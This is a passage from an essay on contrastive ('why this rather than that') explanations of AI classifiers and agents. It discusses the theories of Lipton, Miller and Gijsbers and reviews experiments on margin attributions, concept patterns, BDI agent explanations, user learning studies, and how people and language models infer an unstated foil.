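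We can't recover the separate margins from the probability, either. A classifier in which crow led both rivals by about 2.6 would also give crow a probability of 0.868. So if contrastive explanations are parts of a full explanation, the full explanation has to include the separate margins as well as the probability they produce.

Gijsbers argues that nobody ever gives a full explanation of an ordinary event. In his example, a colleague falls past his office window. Hearing that the colleague jumped from the roof helps, but one can go on to ask about his state of mind, why he never saw a psychiatrist, and so on without end. A classifier is an unusually favourable case for full explanation because its list of foils is fixed, so we can write down every margin. But the list contains only the classes somebody chose to include, and squirrel is not among them. Each margin can also be explained further,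 by the features and weights, then by the photographs used in training, and then by whatever led someone to collect those photographs.

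## Do explanations that cite differences do better when tested?

Nobody gives a full explanation, so people have to choose which part to give. Lipton and Miller both argue that a contrastive answer is easier to give than a full one and closer to what the asker wants. This could be true even if every contrastive explanation reduces to an ordinary one. It combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the differences an explanation cites caused the model's choice. The second is that such explanations help people understand or predict the system. The third is that the explainer can work out which foil the asker has in mind. Even perfect guesses about foils would not be evidence for the difference condition, because it selects causes only after the foil is given.

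### Did the cited features move the model?

To test the first claim, researchers change something that an explanation cites and check whether the output changes accordingly. Explanations of the margin did better than explanations of a single score both when Wang and Wang blurred parts of images and when Visser and colleagues removed concepts.

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, tested a method that can explain either one class or the choice between two. To explain one class, they collect up to 60 images that the network assigns to it, find the activity in a hidden layer that supports the class, and sort it into six recurring patterns. They illustrate each pattern with a small crop from a photograph. As a test, they stacked the six crops into a new image and ran the network on it. A ResNet-50 output the intended class for 710 of ImageNet's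 1,000 classes, even though every crop came from a photograph that it had classified as something else. For example, it output "basketball" for a stack of crops from pictures it had classified as a balloon, a racket, volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball.

The 71% is therefore a result about single-class explanations. It shows that six patterns are often sufficient to produce "basketball", but not that they explain why the network chose basketball rather than volleyball. The figure also depends on the layer, since patterns from an earlier layer worked for only 30% of classes.

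To contrast two classes, Herdt and Otero Baguer trained a small linear classifier to separate hidden-layer activations that support class A from those that support class B. This gives a direction from B to A. They took images that the network assigned to B and shifted their activations in that direction, using whichever of ten distances most favoured A. The ResNet-50 switched to A, with an average probability of at least 0.1, for about 34% of the pairs they tried. A version trained to resist deliberately misleading images switched for about 80%. They picked the target classes at random, so most pairs were probably much less alike than a crow and a magpie. As with copied activations, the shift may put the network into a state that no photograph would produce.

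A more convincing test used photographs of dogs. The separate explanations for "Alaskan malamute" and "Siberian husky" looked almost the same, because both consisted mostly of noses, eyes and ears. But the patterns that favoured malamute over husky included grass and the tops of human heads. Herdt and Otero Baguer pasted a picture of a person into 60 photographs that the network had classified as huskies. The average probability of husky fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and that of malamute rose from 0.203 to 0.265. With a black patch in the same place instead, the probabilities were 0.342 for husky and 0.189 for malamute.

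This result bears indirectly on the difference condition. Noses and ears support both breeds, whereas the human heads appeared only on the malamute side and affected the choice. But the result covers only one pair of classes, and the person came from a photograph that the network had classified as a malamute, so the crop may have contained something else that favoured malamute.

Removing what distinguishes the fact doesn't always produce the foil. Herdt and Otero Baguer also studied a network that identifies tumours in tissue samples, including basal cell carcinoma and trichoblastoma, two skin tumours that look alike. In images of trichoblastoma, they hid the 20% of pixels that most favoured it over carcinoma, and the average maximum probability of carcinoma rose from 0.013 to 0.408. But in images of carcinoma, hiding the pixels that favoured carcinoma lowered the probabilities of both tumours.

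In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) measured how much the foil changes an attribution. They trained text classifiers to sort biographies into five medical occupations and descriptions of animals into eight groups. For each classifier, they compared an attribution of the winning class's score with an attribution of its margin over a foil. For classifiers based on RoBERTa, an early language model, the two attributions ranked the words almost identically, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. The correlations were 0.70 to 0.86 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.79 for T5, another early model. In the invented example of the bird classifier, the correlation between ranking features by crow score and by margin over magpie is only 0.3, so the example makes the foil look more important than it was for most of these classifiers.

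The two attributions differed more when the classifier's choice between its top two classes was less certain. Eberle and colleagues caution that the foil might matter more with hundreds of closely related classes.

Newer studies don't settle how much the contrast helps. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) describes a method that contrasts activations. On a news-classification task, the method outperformed competing methods in tests that remove words in order of their supposed importance. But some of those methods work quite differently, for example by using the network's attention weights, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast.

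Tan and colleagues tested their margin attributions for language models by hiding parts of the prompt. On average, hiding about two of the highest-ranked tokens was enough to make the model replace its wrong token, though not necessarily with the better token they had used as the foil. For many failures in mathematics, the attributions were uninformative. In one, a small model had calculated that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1.

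When Tan and colleagues found an explanation, it was most often that a relevant word had too little influence. For example, a small model used a comma after the user had forbidden commas. The word "commas" in the instruction did not reduce the comma's margin over "and" in that model, but it did in a larger one. The difference condition can apply here, because one model's run contains an influence that is missing from the other's. But this explains a difference between two models, which is another of Gijsbers's contrasts of parallels.

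None of these tests can show whether Lipton's condition or an explanation of the margin is right. A feature might add 0.4 to the crow score and nothing to the magpie score. Under a strict reading of Lipton's condition, we could cite this feature but not the glossy head. Yet removing either one reduces the margin by 0.4, so an experiment that measures only the choice between crow and magpie would give the same result for both. We would need to study the people who receive explanations to find out whether a good explanation has to cite a cause without a counterpart.

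### Do people understand the system better?

Eberle and colleagues also studied how people answer contrastive questions themselves. They asked some people to mark the words in 100 biographies that explained why someone was described as, say, a surgeon. Others marked the words that explained why the person was described as a surgeon rather than, say, a physician. The second group marked four words on average, and the first marked eight. As Lipton's condition would predict, in one surgeon's biography the second group didn't mark "medical degree", which a physician would have too.

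However, the two groups had partly different guidelines, which may have affected how many words they marked. People who answered different questions agreed on which words to mark about as well as people who answered the same question. The margin attributions matched people's contrastive answers no better than the single-score attributions did. These people were also explaining a description of a person, not a classifier's output.

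Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested explanations that leave out what the fact and the foil share. BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents are programs that choose actions by working through a tree of goals and plans. In one example, an agent that wants coffee gets its own staff card so that it can use the office kitchen. A full explanation of why it got the card has six parts, including that Ann was not in her office, where it could also have got coffee. The explanation of why it got its own card rather than a colleague's has two parts: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. Winikoff generated explanations for 1,000 random trees and found that as the full explanations grew longer, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length.

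These agents are not classifiers. For each option the agent rejected, the tree lists conditions that either held or didn't. Ann's absence kept the agent from getting coffee in her office, much as the lack of an invitation could keep Lewis from going to Oxford. A run of the bird classifier contains no comparable condition for "magpie".

In the human evaluation, some participants received full explanations, some contrastive ones and some none. The explanations concerned a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Winikoff analysed 104 responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently. When participants compared the two types of explanation, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. Ratings of the explanations' quality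 and level of detail did not differ significantly.

People trusted the systems more after contrastive explanations than after full ones, by half a point on a five-point scale. But neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people who received no explanation, so the full explanations may have reduced trust rather than the contrastive ones increasing it. People who received contrastive explanations rated their own understanding higher in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). Even if there were no real difference, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. The evaluation bears on part of the difference condition, since the contrastive explanations excluded what the fact and foil shared. But it measured how well people thought they understood the systems, not how well they could predict them.

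Winikoff also mentions a study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, who found no significant difference in understanding between contrastive and ordinary explanations. But people who received contrastive explanations were better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer benefit in an experiment with 628 people. A simulated system recommends one of seven exercises for a fictional person. It scores each exercise by adding up weighted considerations, such as the person's goals and fitness, much as the bird classifier does. A contrastive explanation cites the considerations that contribute different amounts to the scores of the two exercises being compared.

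One of the fictional people, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommends pilates rather than resistance training, and the contrastive explanation is that pilates is better for flexibility, although resistance training may build more muscle. The ordinary explanation also mentions that pilates suits her fitness level and her preference for indoor group activities. This method is closer to explaining the margin than to applying Lipton's condition, because it can cite a consideration that supports both exercises if it supports one more than the other.

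Participants first chose exercises for five people without help. They then made fourteen more choices, with help in every group but one, and a final five without help. The last column gives the average share of correct answers in the final five, adjusted for scores on the first five.

| Group | Explanation | Correct in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 32% |
| Ordinary | Everything that supports the recommendation | 39% |
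| Predicted foil | Differences from a choice that many people would probably make | 47% |
| Participant's own foil | Differences from the participant's first choice | 43% |
| Random foil | Differences from another exercise picked at random | 41% |

The group with predicted foils did significantly better than the group with ordinary explanations. The group with random foils did only slightly better than the ordinary group, so citing differences from just any alternative may not be enough. But the gap between the two foil groups was only marginally significant.

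Surprisingly, explanations based on the participants' own foils didn't do significantly better than ordinary ones. This may be partly because participants whose first choice matched the recommendation received an ordinary explanation instead.

Buçinca and colleagues measured how well people learned to choose exercises, not how well they understood the system. The system deliberately made wrong recommendations about 29% of the time, basing them on a model of how lay people choose. Someone who had learned to choose perfectly would therefore have mispredicted those recommendations.

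There is some evidence about language models too. According to Eberle and colleagues, Yin and Neubig concluded from a 2022 user study on predicting a model's behaviour that contrastive explanations were more intuitive and fine-grained. In 2021, Paranjape and colleagues found that people preferred contrastive explanations in commonsense reasoning. These findings support the use of a foil, but they don't show that the cited causes must lack a counterpart.

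*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a more direct measure of understanding. Participants saw plots overlaid with heat maps and learned to predict whether a classifier would output class A or class B. In the final test, they no longer saw the classifier's answers and were scored on the share they predicted correctly. The experiment varied the accuracy of the heat maps, not whether they were contrastive. With only two classes, a contrast would probably have made little difference.

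A similar experiment with the bird classifier could show one group the features that contribute to the crow score and another the features that contribute to its margin over magpie. Both groups would then predict the output for the same photograph with the beak removed. People who had seen that the beak contributes 2.0 of the 4.3 might wrongly expect the output to change. To test Lipton's condition itself, a third group would have to see only the causes with no counterpart, and all three groups would need the same foil. None of these studies made that comparison.

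### Working out an unstated foil

*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) studied how people work out a foil that the asker hasn't named. The researchers gave 200 people fifteen short stories, three versions of each of five scenarios. One group read a question about each story, such as why Sally opened the window, and chose which of three foils the asker had in mind. Three other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

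Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the choice of foil (0.82), followed by judgements of closeness (0.62) and of what people expected beforehand (0.58). In one story, Frank wants cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would work better than opening a window. Before anyone acts, Frank might seem the most likely person to do something. But after learning that Sally opened the window, people can infer that the person asking the question expected her to turn on the air conditioning.

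The stories had no real asker with a foil in mind, so the experiment measured how people interpret such questions, not how often their interpretations are right. The results still suggest a problem with one common way of choosing a foil for a classifier, which is to take the class closest to the output according to the model. Buçinca and colleagues also criticise this method. For the bird in the garden, that class is magpie, but someone who often sees gulls there may want to know why the classifier didn't output gull.

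Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, 50 times per story. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's in 10. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, matched people's choice in 6 and 5 stories, about as many as expected from guessing. The models' judgements of what could have happened instead did not reliably predict the foils they chose. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. For now, Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask a chatbot a why-question may need to state the foil.

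A wrong guess about the foil can remove the information the asker wanted. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suggests they may not have been thinking about tossing.

Winikoff's method can also avoid guessing. If the asker names no foil, the explanation includes every factor that would appear in the explanation for at least one possible foil. If we did this for the bird in the garden, using the features that met Miller's conditions for magpie or gull, the answer would include the belly, the head, the tail and the missing wing patch. Two foils already bring in four of the six features, so with the 999 foils in ImageNet, the answer might leave out very little.
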